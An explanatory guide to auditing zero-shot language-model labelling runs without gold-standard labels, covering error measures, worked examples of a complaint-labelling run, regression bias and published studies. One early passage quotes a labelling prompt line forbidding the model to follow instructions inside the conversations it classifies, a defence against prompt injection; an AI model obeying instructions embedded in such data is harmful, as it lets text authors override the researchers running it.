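# Auditing zero-shot language model labels when there is no gold standard

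## What a labelling run is and what "no gold standard" means

Zero-shot labelling means having a large language model sort texts into categories from written instructions, with no labelled examples of the task. An agency might use it to find the complaints among a million public comments, and a political scientist might use it to pick out the speeches that mention taxes. Nobody has to train a classifier first, and each label costs a fraction of a cent, so people now label collections too large for any team to read. Often they have nothing trustworthy to compare the labels with. Auditing a labelling run means finding out how often the labels are wrong, in which direction and on which texts, and then deciding whether they are good enough for their purpose.

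### How a run works

A run begins with a codebook, which defines each category and the rules for applying it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes the usual steps. The researcher turns the codebook into a system prompt, a block of instructions that stays the same for every text. Each text then goes to the model in a separate call. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and builds its answer from the likely ones. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters that choice, and at zero the answers are nearly but not fully repeatable. Free-form answers vary in wording ("two", "this conversation scores a 2"), so the researcher forces them into a fixed format, such as a single integer. A script stores each result with the text's identifier.

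The instructions can be very short. In one prompt from *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), the model must judge whether the last message of a chatbot conversation is likely to be part of the user's work, and may answer only 1 or 0. The prompt includes an example of each answer, a request to rewrite a complaint to a human-resources office (1) and a question about ice and pimples (0), so it is not strictly zero-shot. Another line forbids the model to follow any instructions inside the conversation, which is sensible when the texts are themselves commands to a chatbot.

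Social scientists adopted the method early, and according to *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a growing share of their empirical work relies on such labels. For content moderators, the codebook is the platform's policy. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model's input is an instruction, a policy and a piece of content joined end to end, and its output is the probability that the content breaks the policy. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify describe this arrangement as flexible because moderators can adjust the rules in ordinary language. But a complete policy does not guarantee good labels. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky and found that giving them the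 platform's full policy did not close a gap in their performance.

According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of its review work for some content formats by the end of 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that its newest systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans. In the statement Harrison Dupré quotes, Meta did not explain how it decided what counted as a mistake, so the percentage is hard to interpret.

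Firms also sort text for their own information. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations automatically and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of usage. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, analysed 4,459,238 of its users' conversations from April 2025. Others want the labels only as training data for a separate classifier, one of the uses listed in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023). That classifier can then learn the labelling model's mistakes.

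### Counting the errors in one run

Take an invented case, the comment run. A public agency has 1,000,000 comments and wants to know which are complaints. In truth 80,000 are. The model labels 100,000 comments as complaints and is right about 68,000 of them, so it misses 12,000. A table that crosses the model's labels with the true categories is known as a confusion matrix:

| | True complaint | Not a complaint | Total |
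|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model labels "complaint" | 68,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| Model labels "not a complaint" | 12,000 | 888,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 920,000 | 1,000,000 |

The agency itself has only the right-hand column. Everything an audit tries to learn lies in the other two, and the usual measures are ratios of their cells:

| Measure | Definition | Comment run |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (or recall) | Share of true complaints that the model labels as complaints | 68,000 / 80,000 = 85% |
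| Specificity | Share of non-complaints that the model labels as such | 888,000 / 920,000 = 96.5% |
| Precision | Share of comments labelled "complaint" that truly are complaints | 68,000 / 100,000 = 68% |
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that are right | 956,000 / 1,000,000 = 95.6% |
| Prevalence | True share of complaints | 80,000 / 1,000,000 = 8% |
| Apparent prevalence | Share of comments the model labels as complaints | 100,000 / 1,000,000 = 10% |

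A rule labelling every comment "not a complaint" would reach 92% accuracy without finding a single complaint, so the accuracy of 95.6% is less impressive than it sounds. Precision is much lower than specificity because non-complaints outnumber complaints by more than eleven to one, so an error rate of only 3.5% among them yields 32,000 false alarms. Precision therefore changes with prevalence. With sensitivity and specificity held fixed, it would fall to about 20% in a collection where 1% of comments were complaints and rise to about 91% where 30% were. An auditor can therefore learn little about one collection from a precision figure measured on another with a different mix.

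Apparent prevalence follows from the other quantities. If *p* is the true prevalence, the model's share of positive labels is

*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity),

which here is 0.08 × 0.85 + 0.92 × 0.0348, or 0.068 + 0.032 = 0.10. The misses and the false alarms partly offset each other, and the agency overcounts complaints by 20,000, a quarter of the true number.

Errors also differ in whether they follow a pattern. Fang and colleagues call an error random when it arises unpredictably, from ambiguous wording or chance in the model's output, and pushes the labels in no consistent direction. Systematic error depends on some feature of the item, such as its topic or its writer's dialect. Suppose half the comments came through a website and half through a phone app, with 40,000 true complaints in each half. If the model errs at the same rates on both, each channel shows 10% complaints.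 That figure is too high, but the two channels are correctly shown as equal. Now suppose 24,000 of the 32,000 false alarms come from the app, perhaps because people type more curtly on a phone, while the misses stay evenly split. The website then shows 8.4% and the app 11.6%, although the true rates are equal. The confusion matrix for the whole run is the same in both cases, so an auditor who estimates only overall error rates cannot distinguish them.

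When a category is rare, even random errors don't cancel out in a count. If a model labelled everything correctly and 5% of its labels were then flipped at random, the count would lose 4,000 complaints and gain 46,000 false ones, for a total of 122,000 instead of 80,000.

### Three meanings of "no gold standard"

A gold standard is a set of labels reliable enough to be treated as the truth when counting errors. Occasionally one already exists, as when the category is a politician's party. More often there is none, and people use "no gold standard" to describe three situations that call for different audits.

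Often nobody has labelled the data by hand, although somebody could. The agency in the comment run could get trained readers to label several hundred comments within days. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, shows that even less labelling can be useful. One author labelled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the model's answers. The model's labels for work, coursework or personal use matched the author's in 88% of the 194 conversations compared. This probably overstates agreement somewhat, because the comparison excluded conversations the author found ambiguous. When people can still make the labels, every kind of audit is possible. The auditor can draw a random sample, obtain reference labels (the best human labels available, which may contain errors), estimate each cell of the confusion matrix with a margin of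 error, and correct the agency's count.

In other cases, researchers cannot get hand labels. One reason is privacy. OpenAI states in *How people are using ChatGPT* that its researchers did not read user messages. The team may also lack the expertise, for instance when no one on it reads the language. If the category is rare, hand-labelling can be too expensive. Pangakis and colleagues suggest hand-labelling 250 to 1,250 texts for an ordinary task but warn that categories below 1% may need many more. If a category makes up 0.1% of texts, a random sample of 1,000 would contain one example on average.

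An auditor without a gold standard can rerun the model, alter texts in ways that should not change the labels, compare several models, or borrow the statistical methods that medical researchers use to evaluate a diagnostic test when there is no definitive test to compare it with. These statistical methods produce error rates, but they rely on assumptions that the data cannot fully check. The auditor can also use a stand-in collection. Anthropic tested its definitions and prompts on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, labelled some by hand, and revised until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of them. How well that figure applies to the private conversations depends on how closely they resemble the public ones.

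*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) questions whether a model can do a task if people cannot produce validation data for it. This concern is reasonable when expertise is missing because the task is too hard for people. It is much weaker when the obstacle is privacy, since a conversation that nobody is allowed to read can still be easy to classify.

In the third case, no single right answer exists. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took classification tasks from 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. The three of them labelled the texts independently, using the same written codebooks, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where pairs of coders agreed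 on 53% of the texts on average. A model's measured sensitivity on the emotive rhetoric task would therefore depend on which coder's labels one treated as correct.

Some of this disagreement comes from the codebook and disappears when the codebook is improved. On a task about references to an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the three rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The disagreement that remains after such revision comes from ambiguity in the texts. An auditor can then measure how much careful readers differ, check whether the model's labels fall within that spread, and report a range instead of a single count. If 70,000 of the agency's comments had been plain complaints and another 20,000 had been open to either reading, the accurate way to report prevalence would have been "between 7% and 9%".

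A single run can include English comments that staff could check right away, comments in a language none of them reads, and sarcastic comments that readers would disagree about. These are worth sorting before choosing an audit, partly because the phrase "no gold standard" can make checks that nobody has done yet sound impossible.

### From the early claims to the 2026 survey

The practice spread because of some striking comparisons in 2023. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, on 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, at less than $0.003 a label. Accuracy meant agreement with trained student annotators, and the comparison covered only texts on which two of those annotators agreed, which removed many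 of the hard ones. Even so, on the simplest question, whether a text was relevant, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% across the four datasets, so it got about four labels in ten wrong on one of them despite outperforming crowd workers on average.

Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, had a real gold standard because the task was to guess US senators' parties, which are known, from 500 of their tweets. GPT-4 did better than every individual crowd worker, the combined answer of ten crowd workers, and two political scientists, neither of whom specialised in American politics. Törnberg still warned against assuming that the method would work "out of the box".

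Pangakis and colleagues made validation their main argument two months later. They had GPT-4 repeat 27 annotation tasks from published research, using only datasets that were unlikely to be in the model's training data. Median accuracy was 0.85. The median F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, was 0.707, and on nine tasks precision or sensitivity fell below 0.5. The invented comment run's precision of 0.68 and sensitivity of 0.85 are close to their medians of 0.65 and 0.83.

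Not everyone followed this advice. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers that tested models as annotators or gave guidance on using them. Of these, 85 recommended using models this way, and 48 of the 85 disregarded validation. Meanwhile the models improved. Nakamura and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 models they tested agreed with their human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The coders had no training for the tasks and never discussed hard cases, so a practised team might agree more often. The result is also an average over 14 tasks, so it may not hold for the one task that matters to the agency with a million comments.

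*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) surveys what researchers do in practice, using papers from eight flagship journals: three in political science, three in sociology, *Nature Human Behaviour*, and *PNAS* (psychology papers only). Of 2,143 papers from 2022 to September 2025, 246 contained a keyword such as "GPT" or "language model". From these, two coders kept the 27 in which researchers had prompted a language model to produce a number or category for a social concept. Those papers contained 50 measurement tasks, of which 47 were annotation and three simulated survey respondents. Thirteen of the papers came from *PNAS*, seven from *Nature Human Behaviour* and none from the sociology journals.

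For eight tasks, in six papers, the researchers reported no validation, and five of those tasks were part of the paper's main analysis. In some of these cases, somebody could plainly have made the labels needed for validation. In one paper on misinformation, a model annotated headlines for four concepts and the researchers validated only the most central one. Desai and colleagues could count only what the papers reported, so they may have missed a few unreported checks. For 29 tasks, the prompt or study named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it, and the prompts for only four tasks spelled out what to include and exclude. Only ten of the 27 papers explained what happened to texts for which the model gave no usable answer. Dropping such texts can distort the results if the model refuses some topics more than others.

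Researchers compared most of the validated tasks, 39 of them, with what Desai and colleagues class as gold-standard measurements, a broad category. For 30 tasks they used human data, from annotators who ranged from domain experts to students and crowd workers, and for six tasks they gave no figure for how well the annotators agreed. For 16 tasks they used the output of another program, sometimes an off-the-shelf word-counting tool that they mostly had not tested on their own material. One comparison used only 50 posts out of 68,000. A random sample of 50 from the comment run would contain about four true complaints. If the model's true sensitivity were 85%, it would catch all four roughly half the time, and the auditor would then estimate its sensitivity at 100%.

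## Choosing which errors the audit must measure

The agency in the comment run could send every labelled complaint to a caseworker, publish the number of complaints, compare the website with the phone app, or use the labels in a regression. An error that matters for one use may be harmless for another, so an auditor has to know how the labels will be used before deciding which errors to measure.

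| Use of the labels | Errors to measure | In the comment run |
|---|---|---|
| Act on each label | Precision and sensitivity | 68% and 85% |
| Publish a count | False alarms minus misses | 32,000 − 12,000 = 20,000 too many |
| Compare groups | Sensitivity and specificity within each group | Specificities of 98% and 95% create a false gap of 2.8 points |
| Regression, label as outcome | Whether the average error changes with the predictors | The same false gap, as a coefficient |
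| Regression, label as predictor | Precision, and the share of negative labels that are right | Real differences shrink by a third |

### Single decisions and counts

If a caseworker reads every comment labelled a complaint, precision measures the share of those comments that are complaints, and sensitivity measures the share of all complaints that get read. At three minutes a comment, the 32,000 false alarms would take 1,600 hours to read, and the 12,000 people whose complaints were missed would get no reply. Which is worse depends on the agency. F1 gives precision and sensitivity equal weight, which few agencies would do.

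In a count, misses and false alarms can cancel out completely. With the same 12,000 misses and a specificity of 98.7%, the model would also produce 12,000 false alarms, and the agency would publish the correct total of 80,000 even though 24,000 labels were wrong.

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, came across this with real labels. The study was a search for social-desirability bias, a tendency to give answers that sound acceptable at the expense of accurate ones. It ran three small open models on six sets of tweets that people had already labelled. On 500 tweets, of which 43% were hateful according to the human labels, the models erred in very different ways:

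| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Estimated share hateful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's estimate is exactly right because it missed about 68 hateful tweets and flagged about 68 harmless ones. Someone who checked only the total would have chosen Zephyr, perhaps for moderation, where it would let through almost a third of the hateful tweets. Mistral would be safer for a queue that people review anyway, provided the reviewers had time to clear the six in ten harmless tweets it would flag.

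Zephyr's errors also cancel out only at this mix of tweets. If the hateful share fell from 43% to 20% and Zephyr's error rates stayed the same, the share estimated from its labels would be 33%. A researcher using those labels to track hate speech over time would detect less than half of any change in the hateful share.

When a task has more than two categories, the auditor also needs to know which wrong categories the missed items are put in. People had labelled 67.5% of 280 tweets about abortion as against it. Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9% as against, and Zephyr 27.9%. All three put too many tweets in the category for no stance, which made opinion look milder than it was. Changing the prompt didn't reliably help. A prompt that stressed safety lowered Mistral's figure to 37.1%, and one that let it reason first raised it to 53.9%, still well below the human figure.

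Kotte concludes that researchers should report misses and false alarms for each category alongside the estimated shares, and that advice holds whatever causes the errors. The case for social desirability as the cause is weaker, because the three models differ in base model, data and training all at once, and a bias that can explain both too few and too many hateful labels is hard to test. The models also have only 7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, so the sizes of their errors probably differ from those of the model an agency would use today.

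### Comparisons between groups

Suppose again that half the comments come from the website and half from the phone app, with a true complaint rate of 8% in each. The model's sensitivity is 85% in both channels, but its specificity is 98% on the website and 95% in the app.

| | Website | App |
|---|---:|---:|
| True complaints | 40,000 (8.0%) | 40,000 (8.0%) |
| Complaints the model finds | 34,000 | 34,000 |
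| False alarms | 9,200 | 23,000 |
| Comments labelled "complaint" | 43,200 (8.6%) | 57,000 (11.4%) |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 94.2% |

The agency would conclude that the app draws about a third more complaints than the website, and it might spend money fixing an app that has nothing wrong with it. Both accuracy figures look reassuring, and a significance test would not reveal the error because the gap is about 46 times its standard error. Even with only 900 comments from each channel, a standard test would call the gap significant about half the time. Collecting more comments makes a false finding like this look more certain.

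When the true rate *p* is the same in two groups, the gap in the labels is

*p* × (difference in sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × (difference in false-alarm rate),

which here is 0.08 × 0 + 0.92 × 0.03, or 2.8 points. Had the groups differed by three points in sensitivity instead, the false gap would have been 0.08 × 0.03, about a quarter of a point. For a rare category, then, an auditor comparing groups should look hardest at the false alarms.

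A less accurate model can be better for comparing the channels. Suppose another model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% in both channels. Its accuracy is 89.6%, and it estimates the complaint rate at 16%, twice the true rate. But it gives the same estimate for both channels, so it correctly shows no difference between them. The agency should prefer the first model for the count and the second for the comparison.

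When error rates are equal across groups, the labels shrink the true gap between them by a factor of (sensitivity + specificity − 1). At the comment run's overall rates that factor is about 0.815, so a real difference of 8% against 12% would appear as 10.0% against 13.3%. The direction of the difference stays the same, which is often enough for a comparison.

Error rates do not always differ between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports 21 tests, across three datasets, of whether a model's disagreement with individual human annotators depended on the annotators' demographic group. None was significant after correction for multiple testing. However, these were groups of annotators, while the agency's are groups of texts, and some of the annotator groups had as few as 30 annotations, too few to reveal a three-point difference. The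 result is still a good reason to measure group differences before assuming them. If the auditor finds one, identifying the feature of the texts that causes it is a separate job.

### Regressions

A comparison of two groups is the simplest regression, with the label as the outcome and a single predictor *Z* that is 1 for the app and 0 for the website. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which is about replacing survey respondents with language models, gives the general rule. If the error is the model's value minus the true one, the estimated slope is off by

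Cov(*Z*, error) / Var(*Z*).

In the worked case, the error averages +δ/2 in one half of the data and −δ/2 in the other, so it averages zero overall. The covariance between the error and the indicator for the first half is δ/4, and the indicator's variance is 1/4, so the slope is off by δ. For example, a model that overcounts one channel by a point and undercounts the other by a point gets the total right but produces a false gap of two points between the channels.

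With more predictors, the same condition has to hold for all of them together. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) require the errors to average zero at every combination of predictor values. In a linear regression, a constant nonzero average error would only shift the intercept, but an average error that changes from one kind of text to another can bias the slopes.

In a yes/no category, it changes even when the model errs at random. A wrong label on a true complaint can only lower the count and a wrong label on anything else can only raise it, so a group with more true complaints loses more of them. Random errors therefore pull estimates towards zero, while systematic errors can push them either way. Yang and Wang show the difference by simulating 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raises the chance of an adverse event, with a true logistic coefficient of 1.0:

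| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events in treated patients, 1% in the rest | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events in treated patients, 30% in the rest | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the smallest bias, though only slightly smaller than the third's. Of the two accurate annotators, one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. Because the error rates are invented, the simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often.

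Yang and Wang re-analysed two published studies with real labels. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, which had estimated an effect of 0.44 from human raters' essay scores. When eight models scored the same essays, all eight gave a positive effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Choosing the model that agreed best with the human raters would not have given the estimate closest to the original. That model, with a correlation of 0.73, gave a fairly small effect, and the model with the largest effect had a correlation of only 0.65.

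The other study found that Russian state television mentioned officials more in good economic news than in bad, with a difference of about 0.24. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight reversed it, which would overturn the study's conclusion. The original labels came from crowd workers, so some of the models' disagreement with them may reflect the workers' mistakes. But the models also disagreed with one another on as many as 66% of the items, so they can't all be right.

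Researchers also use labels as predictors. Suppose the agency wants to know whether complaints wait longer for a reply, and complaints actually wait ten days on average while other comments wait five. Of the comments labelled "complaint", 68% are complaints, so that group's average wait is 8.4 days. Of those labelled "not a complaint", 98.7% are labelled correctly, so their average is about 5.1 days. The measured gap is therefore 3.3 days, a third smaller than the true gap of 5. The size of this error depends on precision and on the share of negative labels that are right, because the regression groups comments by label rather than by true category.

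This calculation assumes that a comment's waiting time is unrelated to whether the model mislabels it. If long comments wait longer and also produce more false alarms, the measured gap could be too large. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), which deals mainly with labels used as predictors, warns that ignoring such errors can bias results even when the labels are more than 90% accurate.

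For labels on an ordered scale, such as urgency from 1 to 5, the size of each error also matters. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates errors that land in a neighbouring category from those two or more steps away. If a model rates 10% of comments one step too high and the rest correctly, it raises the average rating by 0.1. If those errors are three steps too high, the model is still 90% accurate, but the average rises by 0.3. Neighbouring errors often occur where careful people would also disagree, while distant ones suggest that the model has misunderstood the scale.

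### How often label errors change a conclusion

Baumann and colleagues measured how often LLM labels lead researchers to wrong conclusions, a problem they call LLM hacking. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social-science studies and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then set up 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a category is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as right-wing economic positions in Conservative versus Labour manifestos. About half of the groupings came from the original data, and the rest split texts by whether they contained a keyword.

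They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction. The overall risk is the average of the error rate for hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference and the error rate for those where they did.

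By this measure the risk was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Random labels had a risk of 53%, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance. The figure for GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, combines three kinds of error. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed the difference in 32% of hypotheses and reversed its direction in 4%. When GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

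A high F1 did not guarantee a low risk. On one task, Baumann and colleagues found cases with an F1 of 93% and a risk of 50%. This may be partly because their F1 averages the categories' scores, weighted by category size. Calculated that way, the comment run's F1 is 0.96, although its F1 for complaints alone is 0.76.

They also looked at what predicts a wrong conclusion. Their predictors together explained 15.4% of the variation. Whether the original analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 56.6% of that explained variation, the task for 20.8%, and how close the result lay to the significance threshold for 10.2%. F1 accounted for 7.7% of the explained variation, or a little over 1% of the total. Including examples in the prompt accounted for 0.1% of the explained variation, and a more detailed prompt for 0.01%.

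Prompts can matter more than these shares suggest. The best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than ten points of F1 on average, and when a better prompt improves the labels, the analysis attributes the improvement to F1 rather than to the prompt. The researchers had also chosen plausible wordings, so few of the prompts were bad.

The definition of a wrong conclusion inflates the headline figure. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model labels give 0.06, the two analyses nearly agree, but the conclusion counts as wrong because only the first value is below 0.05. False differences were common near this threshold, at close to 70%. Baumann and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two estimates in only 58–66% of the wrong conclusions. Counting only those would lower the best models' 31% to roughly a fifth. The definition also misses some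 errors, because the estimates differed in 21–28% of the cases counted as correct.

Treating the human labels as the truth can make models look better or worse than they are. The researchers dropped texts on which annotators disagreed, which probably made the models look better than they would have with those texts included. But some of the datasets were small, one with only 150 tweets. An analysis that small can miss a real difference with human labels and find it with a model's, and the model's correct result is then counted as an error. When the researchers allowed for this uncertainty in the human results, the overall risk stayed about the same.

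The figures so far are for researchers who choose a model and prompt in good faith. Someone who wanted a particular answer could produce false findings much more often. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Among the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

### What has changed with newer models

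All 18 models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested 20 more recent models, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, on two tasks with known answers, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings. In one task, the models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, so none could have been. None of the five newest models flagged more than 2% of the reviews under any setting.

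An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged none of the reviews when it received them one at a time and 11–13% when it received them in batches of ten. Batching saves money, and few people would think to mention it in a paper.

In the other task, the models compared food diaries from pairs of consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The later day actually had fewer calories in 50% of pairs. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect when a model chose the later day in 53% or more of pairs, and they found 44 such cases, some of them among the newest models. With 100 pairs, 53% is well within chance, and their threshold for statistical significance is 59%. Only two runs reached 59%, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In 32 of the 44 cases, the same settings produced no false effect with the next model released. We would expect this if each model had its own quirks, but also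 if many of the 44 cases were due to chance.

These tasks test whether a count is right, which is easier to achieve than errors that are unrelated to a study's variables. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested the harder requirement with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the older open model Qwen3-32B. On about 3,000 online comments they estimated how the share of hate speech differed between platforms, and on about 4,300 protest reports they estimated how types of event varied by year and region. They measured how far the coefficients from the uncorrected labels fell from those based on human labels, in percentage points:

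| Labels in the regression | Hate speech | Protest events |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Small human sample only (300 and 450 texts) | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The model labels did about as well as a few hundred human labels, and sometimes better. That is much less alarming than a 31% rate of wrong conclusions, although the two studies measure different things. The oldest model was the most accurate in both columns, so using a newer model does not remove the need for an audit.

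The totals are similar, but the errors differ in kind. The error from the small human sample is chance error, which shrinks as people label more texts, and an ordinary confidence interval allows for it. The models had already labelled every text, so their error would not shrink in this way, and a confidence interval computed from their labels would not account for it. With 1,200 human labels for the hate speech comments instead of 300, the error from the human sample alone would fall by at least half and be smaller than the error from any of the three models.

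## Checks that need no correct labels

An auditor needs reference labels to measure error rates, but can prove without them that some of the model's labels are wrong. The simplest way is to have the model label the same texts twice, changing only something that should make no difference, such as the order of the categories in the codebook. If the model labels a comment a complaint in one run but not in the other, one of those labels must be wrong.

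The changes also set a minimum on the number of errors. Suppose the agency in the comment run reverses the order of its codebook and 30,000 of the 1,000,000 labels change. The two runs then contain at least 30,000 errors between them, so at least one run contains 15,000 or more. The agency could instead relabel only a random 5,000 comments, where it would see about 150 changes and estimate the rate of change at 3%, give or take half a point.

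A rate like that can look more harmless than it is for a rare category. If half of the 30,000 changes are from complaint to non-complaint and half are the reverse, the model still labels 100,000 comments as complaints, but 15% of the comments it originally labeled as complaints have lost that label. An auditor should therefore report changes as a share of the positive labels as well as of all labels.

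If a comment's label changes between runs, at least one of the labels is wrong, but a label that stays the same can also be wrong. The original run contains 44,000 wrong labels, and a model that mistakes curt comments from the phone app for complaints will probably do so regardless of the order of the categories. The agency should stop when a check fails, but a pass is only weak evidence that the labels are correct.

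The error may also lie in the codebook. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, ambiguous rules account for much apparent annotation error. If the codebook doesn't say whether a sarcastic comment counts as a complaint, neither label is strictly wrong, and a changed label is evidence that the codebook is unclear.

### Valid answers, definitions and examples

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) proposed seven tests of whether a model can apply a codebook. Four of them need no reference labels.

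| Test | What the auditor does | Reference labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid labels | Checks that every answer is a category in the codebook | No |
| Definition recovery | Gives the model a definition copied from the codebook and asks for its category | No |
| Codebook examples | Asks the model to label the codebook's own examples | No |
| Category order | Reverses or shuffles the categories and compares the labels | No |
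| Exclusion rule | Adds an arbitrary exception to the codebook and its trigger to the text | Yes |
| Generic labels | Replaces the category names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | Yes |
| Swapped labels | Attaches each category's name to another category's definition | Yes |

The tests used a codebook that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. The four open models tested had 7 to 12 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's models, so the scores are dated, but the tests work with any model.

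Checking for valid labels comes first because it takes little effort. Mistral-7B, one of the models Halterman and Keith tested, gave no invalid answers in a sample of 24 reports from Pakistan. But in a sample of 62 sentences from party manifestos, where the codebook has 142 categories, 45% of its answers broke the rules on allowable labels. Some named two categories, and others named categories that do not exist. Halterman and Keith's automatic check counted an answer as valid if it contained any allowed label, so an answer naming two categories would pass, and an auditor should instead require exactly one.

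How unusable answers are handled also matters. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, counted them as errors in one dataset and put them all in the "conflict" category in another. If the agency's script stored every unusable answer as "not a complaint", it would lower the model's sensitivity, and the stored labels would not show this. Forcing the model to choose from a fixed list prevents invalid answers but also hides the texts that fit none of the categories.

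The tests with definitions and examples take a few minutes. The auditor gives the model the whole codebook and asks it to label one of the definitions, or an example if the codebook has any, as if it were an ordinary text. The model only has to match that text to the identical words in its prompt, so a model that fails is unlikely to label real comments well.

Passing these tests shows very little about whether a model's labels are correct. Three of the four models did well on the validity, definition and example tests, and Halterman and Keith dropped the fourth, OLMo-7B, because it did so badly. When they compared two of the successful models, Llama-8B and Mistral-7B, with human labels on the same codebook, the weighted F1 scores were only 0.57 and 0.53. The tests are even weaker for a codebook with two categories, because a model that guessed would get half the definitions right.

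### Changing the order of the categories

All four of Halterman and Keith's models changed some labels when the categories came in a different order. He and colleagues measured the effect on a harder task, in which models read a news report and chose which of 15 kinds of action one political actor had directed at another. The distinctions are fine. Under their codebook, for example, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest, and ending it is a concession.

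Researchers gave four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters codebooks of increasing detail. They measured performance with macro-F1, the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores. They then reversed the order of the codebook entries for 312 examples.

| Codebook in the prompt | Macro-F1 | Labels changed by reversing the entries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Category names only | 0.457 | not tested |
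| Names and short definitions | 0.574 | 25.5% |
| Definitions, examples and rules for hard cases | 0.633 | 21.2% |

The richer codebook made the labels better and slightly more stable, but one label in five still depended on the order of its entries. Reordering the entries barely changed accuracy, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Comparing the two accuracy figures alone would therefore not have revealed the problem.

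The same numbers show how much a stability check can miss. Since 21.2% of the labels changed, the average error rate of the two runs had to be at least 10.6%, but it was actually about 38%. These figures imply that between 17% and 27% of the examples received the same wrong label in both orders, and reversing the codebook could not reveal those errors.

The problem was smaller with fewer categories. On 253 examples where the models chose only between cooperation and conflict, reversing the richer codebook changed 13.6% of the labels. He and colleagues give no margins of error for these tests and tried no large models, so the agency's own rate could be much lower. The agency can measure its rate by running the test on its own model.

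### Changing the wording and the settings

The next check is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning and compare the labels. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 versions of a prompt asking what type of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a person or a place. GPT-4o mini labelled 500 questions with each version, at temperature zero. The best version reached 80.8% accuracy and the worst 54.6%, although both asked for the same thing in plain English. On average, two versions gave the same label to about 71% of the questions. Liu wrote every version, so labels might vary even more across prompts written by different researchers.

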